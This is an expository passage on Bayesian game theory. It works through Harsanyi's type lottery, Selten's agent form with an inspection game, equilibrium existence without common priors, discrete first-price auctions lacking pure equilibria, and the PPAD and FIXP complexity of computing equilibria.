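The last step is the lottery that draws the types, which turns a game whose rules the players do not fully know into one whose rules they do know. Write $p_i(t_{-i} \mid t_i)$ for the probability that type $t_i$ of player $i$ assigns to the others having types $t_{-i}$. A lottery with distribution $p$ represents these beliefs if

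$$p_i(t_{-i} \mid t_i) = p(t_{-i} \mid t_i)$$

for every player and every type. Harsanyi calls the players' beliefs consistent if a single distribution $p$ satisfies all of these equations.

Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, calls the lottery a metaphor, because players do not actually start out ignorant of their types and then learn them. The economist Reinhard Selten suggested to Harsanyi a version that avoids this assumption. In Selten's model, every type is a separate player who knows their type from the beginning and chooses a strategy. The lottery then selects one type for each role. The selected players receive the payoffs from their choices, and the others receive zero.

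### The ticket game in agent form

A traveller can buy a ticket or cheat, and an inspector can check the traveller or not. Buying gives the traveller 0. Cheating gains the traveller 3 or 1, depending on the traveller's type, but a traveller who cheats and is checked pays a fine of 4. The two types are equally likely, and only the traveller knows their own type. A check costs the inspector 1, and catching a cheat brings in 3.

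The agent form has three players, each with two actions: the inspector, a high type who gains 3 by cheating, and a low type who gains 1. Each cell below lists their payoffs in that order.

| High type, low type | Check | Do not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheat, cheat** | 2, −1, −3 | 0, 3, 1 |
| **Cheat, buy** | ½, −1, 0 | 0, 3, 0 |
| **Buy, cheat** | ½, 0, −3 | 0, 0, 1 |
| **Buy, buy** | −1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

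The inspector's payoffs are averages over the two types. If only the high type cheats, a check catches a cheat half the time, so the inspector's average payoff from checking is 3/2 − 1 = ½. The travellers' payoffs need no averaging, since the inspector has only one type.

Let $q$ be the probability of a check, and let $h$ and $\ell$ be the probabilities that the high and low types cheat. Cheating gives the high type $3 - 4q$ and the low type $1 - 4q$. A check gives the inspector

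$$\frac{3(h + \ell)}{2} - 1.$$

In equilibrium, the inspector must randomize. If the inspector always checked, both types would buy, and checking would lose 1. If the inspector never checked, both types would cheat, and a check would gain 2. The inspector is willing to randomize only if both actions have the same expected payoff, which requires $h + \ell = 2/3$.

The low type is willing to cheat only if $q$ is at most 1/4. But then the high type gets at least 2 from cheating, so it cheats for certain and $h + \ell$ is at least 1. That contradicts the previous result, so $q$ must be above 1/4 and the low type never cheats, which means $h = 2/3$. The high type randomizes only if its payoff from cheating is zero, so $3 - 4q = 0$ and $q = 3/4$.

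In the only equilibrium, therefore, the inspector checks with probability 3/4, the high type cheats with probability 2/3 and the low type buys. All three have an expected payoff of zero. The low type strictly prefers buying, since cheating would give it 1 − 3 = −2.

The prior affects which type randomizes. If the probability of the high type is only 1/5, that type always cheats, the low type cheats with probability 1/6, and the inspector checks with probability 1/4. The total probability of cheating is 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/6 = 1/3, which again makes the inspector indifferent between checking and not checking.

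### The same game in ex ante form

The ex ante form has two players, and the traveller has four plans, one for each way of assigning an action to each type. The inspector's payoffs are the same as before, but the traveller's are now averages over the two types.

| Traveller's plan | Check | Do not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Always cheat** | 2, −2 | 0, 2 |
| **Cheat only if high** | ½, −½ | 0, 3/2 |
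| **Cheat only if low** | ½, −3/2 | 0, ½ |
| **Always buy** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |

We can ignore "cheat only if low", because it gives the traveller 1 less than "cheat only if high" whatever the inspector does. If $q$ is the probability of a check, the traveller's expected payoff is $2 - 4q$ from always cheating, $3/2 - 2q$ from cheating only if high, and 0 from never cheating.

"Always cheat" is a best response only if $q$ is at most 1/4. For such $q$, "cheat only if high" pays at least 1, so the traveller never uses "always buy". Every plan that the traveller might use then makes a check profitable, and the inspector would check for certain, which contradicts $q \le 1/4$. So the traveller uses only "cheat only if high" and "always buy". The inspector still has to randomize, for the same reasons as in the agent form. If $r$ is the probability of "cheat only if high", the inspector is indifferent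 when

$$\tfrac12 r - (1 - r) = 0,$$

which gives $r = 2/3$. The traveller uses both plans only if they pay the same, so $3/2 - 2q = 0$ and $q = 3/4$. This is the equilibrium of the agent form again, with the traveller's randomization now taking place before the type is known.

Different mixtures of plans can produce the same behavior. If the traveller tosses a coin to choose between "always cheat" and "always buy", each type cheats half the time. The same is true if the coin decides between "cheat only if high" and "cheat only if low". Both mixtures yield $1 - 2q$, and the inspector cannot profit from the difference because only one type is ever present. Nash and Shapley used the same fact in the poker game, where they replaced mixtures over dozens or hundreds of pure strategies with one betting probability for each of a player's eight situations.

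Harsanyi recommended caution with the ex ante form, even though it gives the correct equilibria. It represents a traveller who commits to a plan before knowing the gain from cheating, while a real traveller decides afterward. In Part II of his work (1968), Harsanyi gives a two-person cooperative game that the ex ante form represents very poorly because of this difference in timing. The problem does not arise in the ticket game, because Nash's equilibrium concept does not involve binding agreements between players.

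### Every finite Bayesian game has an equilibrium

By the theorem, a Bayesian game with finitely many players, types and actions has at least one Bayes-Nash equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. *Bayesian Equilibrium Existence Proof* derives this result from the agent form and writes out the case of two players with two types each, though the general argument is no harder.

Let each player $i$ have a finite set $T_i$ of types and a finite set $A_i$ of actions, and let $u_i$ be the player's payoff as a function of everyone's actions and types. We create one agent for every pair $(i, t_i)$ and give that agent the actions in $A_i$. If $a$ lists an action for every agent, the payoff of agent $(i, t_i)$ is

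$$v_{(i,t_i)}(a) = \sum_{t_{-i}} p_i(t_{-i} \mid t_i)\; u_i\bigl(a_{(i,t_i)}, (a_{(j,t_j)})_{j \ne i};\; t_i, t_{-i}\bigr).$$

This sum has one term for each combination of the other players' types. Each term is the payoff from the corresponding agents' actions, weighted by the probability that $t_i$ assigns to that combination. The actions of player $i$'s other types do not appear.

There are finitely many agents, each with finitely many actions, so Nash's theorem gives an equilibrium of the agent form. For each player $i$ and type $t_i$, let $\sigma_i(t_i)$ be the mixture that agent $(i, t_i)$ uses in this equilibrium. Then $\sigma_i$ is a strategy for player $i$ in the Bayesian game.

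It remains to check that no type can gain by deviating. When the agents randomize, the term for a given $t_{-i}$ depends only on agent $(i, t_i)$ and the agents who correspond to $t_{-i}$. The probabilities of all the other agents' actions add up to 1 and drop out. The agent's expected payoff is therefore

$$\sum_{t_{-i}} p_i(t_{-i} \mid t_i)\; u_i\bigl(\sigma_i(t_i), \sigma_{-i}(t_{-i});\; t_i, t_{-i}\bigr) = U_i(\sigma_i(t_i), \sigma_{-i}; t_i),$$

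which is the interim expected payoff of type $t_i$. The same equation holds if the agent switches to another action. Since no agent can gain by switching, no type can either, so the strategies form a Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

Selten's model gives the same result with different payoffs. In the ticket game, the lottery selects each traveller with probability ½, so the high type's expected payoff from cheating is $(3 - 4q)/2$ instead of $3 - 4q$. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number does not change which action is best.

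Nash's theorem also applies to the ex ante form, but that form grows much faster than the agent form. A bidder with 10 possible values and 20 possible bids has 20¹⁰ (about ten trillion) plans. In the agent form, the same bidder becomes 10 agents with 20 bids each. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues use the agent form for first-price auctions, calling it the "type-agent representation".

### Types with probability zero

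The ex ante and interim definitions of equilibrium agree if every player's prior gives positive probability to each of that player's own types. Write $p_i(t_i)$ for that probability. As in the fighting game, the ex ante payoff is a weighted sum with one term for each type:

$$\sum_{t_i} p_i(t_i)\; U_i(\sigma_i(t_i), \sigma_{-i}; t_i).$$

The sum is largest if every type chooses a best response. If some type could gain an amount $d$ by deviating, changing the plan for that type alone would raise the sum by the positive amount $p_i(t_i) \times d$.

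When $p_i(t_i)$ is zero, this increase is zero too. For example, the ticket game could have a third type of traveller, who gains 5 by cheating and has probability zero. This type should always cheat, because cheating gives 1 even if the inspector is certain to check, and 5 − 3 = 2 if the inspector checks with probability 3/4. But whether this type buys a ticket or cheats doesn't change the traveller's ex ante payoff. So the old equilibrium together with "buy if the gain is 5" is an equilibrium of the ex ante form but not a Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

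A type's beliefs can also be undefined, because the formula for conditional probability gives 0/0 when the type has probability zero. The agent form still works if the description of the game specifies those beliefs separately.

We can delete a type if every player gives it probability zero, but deleting it can matter if priors differ and only the type's owner gives it probability zero. Suppose the traveller's prior gives the high type probability zero, while the inspector thinks both types are equally likely. The ex ante form then has an equilibrium in which the inspector checks half the time, the high type cheats with probability 2/3 and the low type buys. The inspector is indifferent, the low type would lose 1 by cheating, and the high type's payoff has no weight in the traveller's ex ante payoff. But a traveller who turned out to be the high type would get 3 − 2 = 1 from cheating, and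 so would cheat for certain. Battigalli rules this out by requiring each player's prior to give positive probability to each of that player's own types.

When types form a continuum, each type may have probability zero, so an ex ante best response can leave some types with a profitable deviation.

### Existence without a common prior

The existence proof does not require any relation between different players' beliefs. The only beliefs that enter an agent's payoff are the probabilities $p_i(t_{-i} \mid t_i)$ that its own type assigns to the other players' types. The agent form is therefore an ordinary finite game even if no single lottery over types could have produced all these probabilities.

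For example, suppose the inspector has two types, idle and busy. A check costs the idle type 1, as before, and the busy type 2. Both types think the traveller is equally likely to be high or low. The high type of traveller thinks the inspector is idle with probability 0.8, and the low type thinks so with probability 0.2.

No common prior can produce these beliefs. The idle and busy inspectors have the same belief about the traveller, so under a common prior the two players' types would be statistically independent. The high and low types of traveller would then have the same belief about the inspector, but their beliefs differ.

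The agent form has four players, and one of its equilibria is in pure strategies: the idle inspector checks, the busy inspector does not, the high type buys and the low type cheats. Each of them is choosing a best response:

- The idle inspector expects a cheat half the time, so a check pays 3/2 − 1 = ½.
- For the busy inspector, a check would pay 3/2 − 2 = −½.
- The high type expects a check with probability 0.8, so cheating would pay 3 − 3.2 = −0.2.
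- The low type expects a check with probability 0.2, so cheating pays 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

The traveller with less to gain is the one who cheats, because that traveller is more optimistic about avoiding a check.

The ex ante form works here too if each player has a separate prior. Battigalli constructs such a prior by averaging the beliefs of a player's types. The traveller's prior assigns 0.4 each to "high and idle" and "low and busy", and 0.1 to each of the other two combinations. The inspector's prior assigns 0.25 to each of the four. Nash's theorem requires a payoff for each player in every cell of the table, but the two players can use different probabilities to calculate theirs.

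Harsanyi credits Selten with noticing that the model with a separate player for each type also works when players' beliefs are inconsistent, meaning that no single lottery could generate them all. The same reasoning applies to the finite first-price auctions that Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues study, in which bidders have subjective priors.

### Harsanyi's case for consistent beliefs

Harsanyi nevertheless recommended a consistent model unless there was a special reason to use another. In Part III (1968), he proved that if the players' beliefs are consistent, the lottery behind them is essentially unique. He interpreted this lottery as the social process that produced the situation, as it would look to an outside observer who has only the information that the players share.

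Economists later turned this recommendation into a general principle, the Harsanyi doctrine. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* describes it as the view that people are "created equal" in their probability assessments when they have no information. On this view, a modeler whose players disagree should start the model before the players learned different things.

Peck objects that this is a matter of faith, which nobody can prove. Even if it is true at some level, the correct model might be impossible to write down, since it might have to start before the players had their DNA. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept that people have personal preferences but, in practice, not that they have personal probabilities. The standard theory of choice under uncertainty, due to the statistician Leonard Savage, derives both.

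A more practical argument for consistency is that people with inconsistent beliefs would accept bets against each other that cannot benefit both. In the example with two types of inspector, suppose the traveller wins 1 from the inspector if the types are "high and idle" or "low and busy", and pays the inspector 2 otherwise. Both types of traveller think they will win with probability 0.8, so they expect to gain 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Both types of inspector think the traveller will win with probability 0.5, so they expect to gain 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Both players want the bet whatever their types, although it only moves money between them. Hellman and Levy, in *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States*, summarize a line of results, begun by the game theorist Robert Aumann, showing that when there are finitely many types, players can agree on such a bet if and only if they have no common prior.

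Without restrictions on beliefs, equilibrium may also predict very little. Battigalli compares it with rationalizability, a weaker requirement. The rationalizable actions are those left after repeatedly removing every action that is not a best response to any belief about the other players' types and remaining actions. Battigalli proves that for any finite game of this kind, some choice of types and beliefs, possibly without a common prior, has an equilibrium in which every rationalizable action occurs. In the original ticket game, this process removes nothing, because either type of traveller would cheat if they expected no check and buy if they expected one, and the inspector would check only if they expected cheating. If beliefs can be chosen freely, equilibrium therefore excludes no action by anyone. With the common prior of one half for each type, it excludes cheating by the low type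 and fixes all the other probabilities.

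## A first-price auction with finitely many values and bids

Suppose $n$ bidders compete for one object in a first-price auction. Each bidder has $k$ possible values, and the seller accepts $m$ different bids, such as whole dollar amounts up to some limit. This is a Bayesian game with finitely many players, types and actions, so by the agent-form argument it has a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies.

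The agent form has $nk$ players with $m$ bids each, and the ex ante form has $n$ players with $m^k$ plans each. Both have $m^{nk}$ pure profiles, because a pure profile in either form assigns one bid to each value of each bidder.

Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon (2021), in *The importance of being discrete*, use the ex ante form to search for pure equilibria by computer. In one of their auctions, each bidder has ten possible values and ten possible bids, so each has 10¹⁰ plans. They first remove every plan with a bid above the bidder's value, which leaves 10! = 3,628,800, and then repeatedly delete plans that are worse than another plan whatever the rivals do.

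### Ties, correlation and overbidding

The tie-breaking rule doesn't affect whether a mixed equilibrium exists, because a different rule changes some of the payoffs but leaves the game finite. The seller can draw the winner at random, favor a particular bidder, keep the object or give it to whichever tied bidder values it most.

Correlation between values doesn't affect existence either, because it changes only the probabilities that each type assigns to the others' values. But it can produce strange equilibria. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2025) consider two bidders whose values are equally likely to be (0, 1), (1/2, 1/2) or (1, 0), with bids in tenths and no bids above value. A bidder with value 1 knows that the rival has value 0 and will bid 0, so the best bid is 1/10, whereas a bidder with value 1/2 knows that they must compete with a rival who also has value 1/2.

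This auction has no monotone equilibrium, meaning one in which a bidder never bids less with a higher value than with a lower one. In such an equilibrium, a bidder with value 1/2 could bid at most 1/10. Against a rival with the same limit, 1/10 is always better than 0, so both would bid 1/10. But each would then prefer to bid 2/10, which earns 3/10 for certain instead of half of 4/10. There is a pure equilibrium in which bidders with value 1/2 bid 3/10 and bidders with value 1 bid 1/10. When two bidders with value 1/2 tie, each expects (1/2 − 3/10)/2 = 1/10, and a bid of 4/10 would earn the same.

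Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that a monotone mixed equilibrium does exist if the values are affiliated, a form of positive correlation that includes independence as a special case. Let $f(v)$ be the probability of a list of values $v$. Affiliation requires

$$f(v \vee v')\, f(v \wedge v') \ge f(v)\, f(v')$$

for any two lists, where $v \vee v'$ takes the higher of the two values for each bidder and $v \wedge v'$ takes the lower. The example violates this condition. For the lists (0, 1) and (1, 0), the right side is 1/9, but the left side is zero because (1, 1) and (0, 0) never occur.

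Papers on discrete auctions usually forbid bids above the bidder's value. Chen and colleagues explain that this rules out unnatural equilibria. Suppose two bidders with known values of 10 and 5 can bid any whole number, and they bid 8 and 7. This is an equilibrium. The first bidder gains 2 and would gain only 1.5 on average from a tie at 7. The second bids more than its value but loses, so it pays nothing. If bids above value are forbidden, the second bidder bids at most 5, so the first never needs to bid more than 6.

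Nash's theorem still applies under the ban on bidding above value, because it allows players to have different strategy sets and every type can still bid 0. Any equilibrium of the restricted game remains an equilibrium if the seller lifts the ban. A bid above value yields a payoff of at most 0, and every type can already guarantee at least that by bidding 0, so no type gains from the additional bids.

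### Two bidders with no pure equilibrium

The theorem guarantees only a mixed equilibrium. *Existence and computation of equilibria of first-price auctions with integral valuations* (2009) studied pure equilibria when values and bids are whole numbers, with ties broken at random or by a second-price auction among the tied bidders. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2024) credit that paper with showing that a pure equilibrium may not exist even with two bidders and two possible values. Their Theorem 3.1 extends the result to approximate equilibria.

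The proof uses an auction with two bidders. Each bidder's value is 0 with probability $q = 151/198$ (about 0.763) and 1 with probability 47/198. The values are independent, bids are multiples of 1/12 from 0 to 1, and ties follow the uniform rule. The agent form has four players with 13 bids each, and the ex ante form has two players with 13² = 169 plans each.

A bidder with value 0 bids 0 in every equilibrium, even if overbidding is allowed. Suppose instead that the highest bid either bidder makes with value 0 is positive. This bid wins at least half the time when the rival also has value 0, and the winner pays for a worthless object. The bidder would do better to bid 0.

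We still have to find the bids of the high types, the bidders with value 1. A high type who bids $b$ wins for certain if $b$ is above the bid of the rival's high type. If the two bids are equal and positive, the chance of winning is $q + (1-q)/2$, or about 0.881. A lower positive bid wins only if the rival has value 0, which has probability $q$. The table gives the expected payoffs, with the best reply to each rival bid in bold.

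| Own bid | Rival's high type bids 0 | Bids 1/12 | Bids 2/12 | Bids 3/12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| 1/12 | **0.917** | 0.808 | 0.699 | **0.699** |
| 2/12 | 0.833 | **0.833** | 0.734 | 0.636 |
| 3/12 | 0.750 | 0.750 | **0.750** | 0.661 |
| 4/12 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The best reply to 1/12 is 2/12, and the best reply to 2/12 is 3/12, because outbidding the rival by one step is worth the higher price. Against 3/12, beating a rival with value 1 requires a bid of 4/12, which pays only 0.667. The best reply is instead 1/12, which wins against a rival with value 0 and pays 0.699. 1/12 is also the best reply if the rival's high type bids more than 3/12.

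The best replies therefore cycle from 1/12 to 2/12 to 3/12 and back to 1/12. A pure equilibrium would need two bids that are best replies to each other, or one that is a best reply to itself. No such bids exist, because the cycle has three steps and every other bid leads into it.

By Theorem 3.1, for any margin below 1/72, some auctions have no pure profile in which every type is within that margin of its best payoff. In the pure profile closest to equilibrium in this auction, both high types bid 2/12. Each gets 0.734 and could get 0.750 by bidding 3/12, a gain of about 0.0156, which is slightly more than 1/72.

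Pure strategies can fall short of equilibrium by much more than this. Suppose that values of 0 and 1 are equally likely, bids are in hundredths, and bids above value are forbidden. If both high types bid 0.49, each has an expected payoff of 3/4 × 0.51 = 0.3825. A bid of 0.50 would win for certain and yield 0.50, a gain of 0.1175. A bid of 0.01 would yield 0.495 on average. Every other pure profile gives some high type an even larger gain, from dropping to 0.01 when bids are higher or from outbidding the rival when they are lower. A finer grid of bids does not eliminate these gains.

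### The mixed equilibrium

In the auction with bids in twelfths, a bid of 1/12 gives a high type an expected payoff of at least 0.699, whatever the rival's high type does. A bid of 0 gives at most 0.5, and a bid of 4/12 or more gives at most 0.667, so a high type bids only 1/12, 2/12 or 3/12 in equilibrium. The two bidders are interchangeable, so Nash's symmetry theorem guarantees an equilibrium in which both high types use the same mixture of bids.

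Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be the overall probabilities that a bidder bids 1/12, 2/12 and 3/12. Since only high types make these bids, $x + y + z = 1 - q$. If a high type uses all three, they must have the same expected payoff $w$:

$$\tfrac{11}{12}\left(q + \tfrac{x}{2}\right) = w, \qquad \tfrac{10}{12}\left(q + x + \tfrac{y}{2}\right) = w, \qquad \tfrac{9}{12}\left(1 - \tfrac{z}{2}\right) = w.$$

In each equation, the fraction in front is the gain from winning and the bracket is the chance of winning, with ties counted as half. Dividing by the fractions gives winning chances of $12w/11$, $12w/10$ and $12w/9$. If we subtract the second chance from the sum of the first and third, the unknown probabilities combine into $x + y + z$:

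$$12w\left(\tfrac{1}{11} - \tfrac{1}{10} + \tfrac{1}{9}\right) = 1 - \frac{x + y + z}{2} = \frac{1 + q}{2} = \frac{349}{396}.$$

The bracket on the left equals 101/990, so $w = 1745/2424$, or about 0.72. The first equation now gives $x = 2(12w/11 - q) = 454/9999$. This is the overall probability of a bid of 1/12, so we divide by 47/198 to find how often a high type makes it, which is 908/4747. The other two probabilities follow in the same way:

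| Bid | Probability for the high type | Chance of winning | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| 1/12 | 908/4747 ≈ 0.191 | 0.785 | 0.720 |
| 2/12 | 2233/4747 ≈ 0.470 | 0.864 | 0.720 |
| 3/12 | 1606/4747 ≈ 0.338 | 0.960 | 0.720 |
| 4/12 | 0 | 1 | 0.667 |

Bids above 4/12 also win for certain but cost more, so no bid gives a payoff above 0.72. A bidder with value 0 cannot gain from a positive bid, because it would sometimes win and the bidder would then lose money. The strategies are therefore a Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

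There is no other equilibrium, symmetric or not. Call the two high types A and B, and suppose A never bids 3/12. The table of payoffs shows that B then does better by bidding 2/12 than 1/12, whether A bids 1/12 or 2/12, so B never bids 1/12. Against B's remaining bids, 2/12 and 3/12, A does better by bidding 3/12 than 2/12. A therefore never bids 2/12 and must always bid 1/12. B's best reply is then 2/12, but A's best reply to that is 3/12, which contradicts the assumption that A never bids 3/12. Similar arguments rule out a high type who never bids 1/12 or never bids 2/12. Both high types must therefore use all three bids, and the equations have only one solution.

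If the seller kept the object after a tie, the high types' best replies would follow the same cycle, so there would still be no pure equilibrium. The mixed equilibrium's probabilities for the three bids would change to about 0.321, 0.393 and 0.286, and the high type's expected payoff would fall to 0.699.

### How often a pure equilibrium exists

Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon investigated how common such failures are when values and bids come from the same evenly spaced grid, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Values are independent, and every value on the grid is equally likely. They considered first-price auctions and all-pay auctions, in which every bidder pays their bid but only the highest bidder wins. Depending on the rule for ties, either the winner is chosen at random or nobody wins. They excluded weakly dominated strategies, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse.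 The table shows whether their search found a pure equilibrium, with a dash where they did not search.

| Auction | Bidders | After a tie | 6 values | 7 values | 8 values | 9 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 3 | Random winner | Yes | No | Yes | – |
| First-price | 3 | No winner | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| All-pay | 2 | Random winner | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| All-pay | 2 | No winner | Yes | No | No | Yes |
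| All-pay | 3 | Random winner | No | No | – | – |
| All-pay | 3 | No winner | Yes | No | – | – |

The existence of a pure equilibrium follows no simple trend as the number of values grows. In the first-price auction with three bidders, six values and random tie-breaking, one pure equilibrium has all bidders bid 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 and 3 for values 0 to 5. With a seventh value, the auction has no pure equilibrium.

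The published results also include a first-price auction with two bidders, ten values and random tie-breaking, listed as having no pure equilibrium. This entry conflicts with a proposition in the same paper, which says that when the number of values is even, it is an equilibrium for both bidders to bid half their value, rounded down. The proposition is correct. With values from 0 to 9, a rival who follows this rule is equally likely to bid 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. A bid of $b$ up to 4 therefore yields

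$$(v - b)\,\frac{b + \tfrac12}{5},$$

which is largest at the whole number nearest to $v/2 - 1/4$. That number is half the value, rounded down. Bidding 5 or more doesn't help, since 5 already wins for certain and pays less than the best bid in this range.

With eleven values, the rule fails for a bidder with value 10. Bidding 5, as the rule requires, gives an expected payoff of 5 × 10.5/11, or about 4.77, but bidding 4 gives 6 × 9/11, or about 4.91. Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon prove that no symmetric pure equilibrium exists with eleven values or any larger odd number. They point out that Cox, Roberson and Smith wrongly assumed such an equilibrium in a 1982 experiment with two bidders, an odd number of values and random tie-breaking.

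If nobody wins after a tie, a first-price auction with three bidders and $S \geq 5$ possible values has no symmetric pure equilibrium either. In such an equilibrium, a bidder with value 2 would have to bid 1, a bidder with value 3 would have to bid 2, and a bidder with value 4 would have to bid 2 or 3.

- If value 4 bids 2, that bid gains 2 and wins when both rivals have one of the values 0, 1 and 2, so it yields 2 × 3²/$S$² = 18/$S$². A bid of 3 would beat at least five values and yield at least 25/$S$².
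- If value 4 bids 3, that bid gains 1 and beats four values, so it yields 16/$S$². A bid of 2 would yield 18/$S$².

The pure equilibria in the table for this kind of auction must therefore be asymmetric, with bidders using different plans even though their values have the same distribution.

All-pay auctions with at least eleven values have no symmetric pure equilibrium under either tie-breaking rule, however many bidders there are. The reasoning is simplest with two bidders and no winner after a tie. Let $x$ be the highest value, so each value has probability $1/(x+1)$. In a symmetric equilibrium, the bid can rise by at most one step from each value to the next. If the two highest values made the same bid, a bidder with value $x$ could pay 1 more and beat at least two more values, a gain of at least $2x/(x+1)$, which is more than 1. If the bid rose at both of the last two steps, the same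 bidder could save 1 by bidding one step less and lose only $x/(x+1)$. Otherwise, the bid rises only at the last step, and a bidder with value $x - 1$ could pay 1 more for a gain of at least $2(x-1)/(x+1)$, which is also more than 1.

The choice of grid can also restore a pure equilibrium. Suppose a first-price auction has three bidders, values that are multiples of 3, bids that are multiples of 2, and no winner after a tie. If the rivals bid two thirds of their values, a bidder with value $3j$ who bids $2i$ has an expected payoff proportional to $(3j - 2i)i^2$. This is largest at $i = j$, so bidding two thirds of one's value is a best response. But if the seller also accepts odd bids, a bidder can bid $2j - 1$ instead of $2j$ and beat the same rivals at a lower price.

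The existence theorem still holds when the only equilibria are mixed, but it is less clear that these equilibria describe how people bid. A bidder in a mixed equilibrium gains nothing by randomizing, since every bid in the mixture has the same expected payoff. The traditional explanation is that players randomize to keep their opponents guessing. Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon object that bidders in an auction are already uncertain about their rivals' bids because they don't know one another's values. They conjecture that studies of actual auctions would find little random bidding.

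### The second-price auction

None of these difficulties arises in a second-price auction with private values if bidders can bid exactly what the object is worth to them, because bidding one's value is always a best response. This pure equilibrium does not depend on the prior or on correlation between values. The tie-breaking rule doesn't matter either, since a bidder who ties at their own value would pay that value if they won and so gain nothing.

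If the auction with values 0 and 1 were a second-price auction, both bidders would bid their values. A high type would get the object for free if the rival had value 0 and would gain nothing otherwise. Its expected payoff would be 151/198, or about 0.763, compared with 0.72 in the mixed equilibrium of the first-price auction.

If nobody wins after a tie, bidding one step above one's value is as good as bidding the value itself. The higher bid matters only when the best rival bid equals the bidder's value, and the bidder then wins but gains nothing at that price. Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon show that the equilibria in undominated strategies are exactly those in which each bidder bids their value or one step more.

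In a second-price auction, a bidder may have no bid that is best against all rival bids if the grid of allowed bids leaves out her value. Suppose she values the object at 2.5, bids must be whole numbers, and ties are broken at random. If the highest rival bid is 2, a bid of 3 wins and gains 0.5, while a bid of 2 ties and gains 0.25 on average. If the highest rival bid is 3, a bid of 3 ties and loses 0.25 on average, while a bid of 2 loses nothing. We therefore need Nash's theorem again to guarantee an equilibrium.

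## Computing the equilibrium of a discrete auction

Nash's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium for every auction with finitely many values and bids but does not provide a fast way to find one. In the auction with bids in twelfths, we narrowed a high type's bids down to three and then solved three equations. With 10 bidders, 10 values each and 10 bids, the agent form has 100 agents, and each may use any of 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 sets of bids. That makes about 10³⁰¹ combinations, each with its own system of equations.

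Computer scientists call a method efficient, or polynomial-time, if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. Checking a proposed equilibrium is easy by this standard. The only difficulty is ties: with 30 rivals, there are more than a billion sets of rivals who might share the highest bid $b$. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2024) avoid listing them by adding one rival at a time. Let $g_j$ be the probability that rival $j$ bids exactly $b$, and $G_j$ the probability that $j$ bids less. If $T_{\ell,r}$ is the probability that exactly $r$ of the first $\ell$ rivals bid $b$ and the others bid less, then

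$$T_{\ell+1,\,r+1} = g_{\ell+1}\,T_{\ell,r} + G_{\ell+1}\,T_{\ell,\,r+1}.$$

For 30 rivals, this requires only 496 numbers. The chance of winning is the sum of the final probabilities, each divided by $r + 1$. A computer can therefore quickly test whether any type would gain from a different bid.

### Following a path to its end

Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD in 1994 for search problems whose solutions exist because a path with a beginning must also have an end. Its model problem uses a directed graph, a network of points joined by arrows, in which each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. The graph is too large to list, so the input includes two short programs that compute the next and previous points. The input also includes one end of a path, a point with an arrow out but none in. The task is to find any other end of any path.

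Another end must exist. A path from the known end cannot return to a point it has already visited, because that point would then have one arrow in too many. The number of points is finite, so the path must stop. But it may be long. If 100 binary digits identify each point, there can be 2¹⁰⁰ points, and visiting them all at a billion steps per second would take about 40 trillion years. Nobody knows an efficient general method for finding another end.

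The walk through doors in the proof of Brouwer's theorem is such a path. Its points are the small triangles, and the arrows point so that label 1 is on the left when the walk goes through a door. If the labels on the boundary allow only one outside door, that door is the known end. Every other end is a triangle with all three labels. If the triangles are small enough, the function barely moves the points in such a triangle, so the path leads to an approximate fixed point.

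Nash's second proof connects this to equilibria. Chen and colleagues use a bound due to Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis for games with payoffs between 0 and 1 and $m$ actions per player. If Nash's map changes no probability by more than

$$\frac{\eta^2}{16m^3},$$

then no player can gain more than $\eta$ by deviating. For three bids and $\eta = 0.01$, the probabilities may change by at most about 0.0000002. This precision takes only a few more digits to write down than $\eta$ itself, so finding an approximate mixed equilibrium of a discrete auction belongs to PPAD.

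A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to PPAD and every other PPAD problem can be efficiently translated into it. An efficient method for one PPAD-complete problem would therefore give an efficient method for every problem in PPAD, including finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game. *On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions* cites cryptographic evidence that no such method exists, because one would contradict assumptions on which some encryption relies. A proof that no such method exists would also settle the P versus NP problem.

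Exact equilibria can involve irrational probabilities. Etessami and Yannakakis defined another class, FIXP, for exact fixed points and proved that finding an exact equilibrium of a three-player game is FIXP-complete. Even second-price auctions can be this hard when they have several items and bidders with limited budgets, who may not be able to afford to bid their full value for every item. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (Shimizu, 2026) proves FIXP-completeness for three such models, in which software adjusts bids or participation to meet a financial constraint.

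### Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists

A pure equilibrium may not exist, so we first have to decide whether there is one. This question is in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. Here the proof is the equilibrium itself. A question is NP-complete if it is both in NP and NP-hard.

A mixed equilibrium always exists, so NP-hardness is not a suitable measure of how hard it is to decide whether there is one. Finding one is also unlikely to be NP-hard. If it were, we could translate any logical formula into an auction and tell from any equilibrium of that auction whether some assignment makes the formula true. When no assignment does, the equilibrium would be a short proof of that, and most computer scientists doubt that every such formula has a short proof.

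This table shows what was known in October 2026 about first-price auctions with finitely many values and bids and the uniform tie-breaking rule:

| Values | Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists | Finding an approximate mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, subjective priors | NP-complete | PPAD-complete |
| Correlated, common prior | NP-hard | PPAD-complete |
| Independent, common prior | Open | Open |

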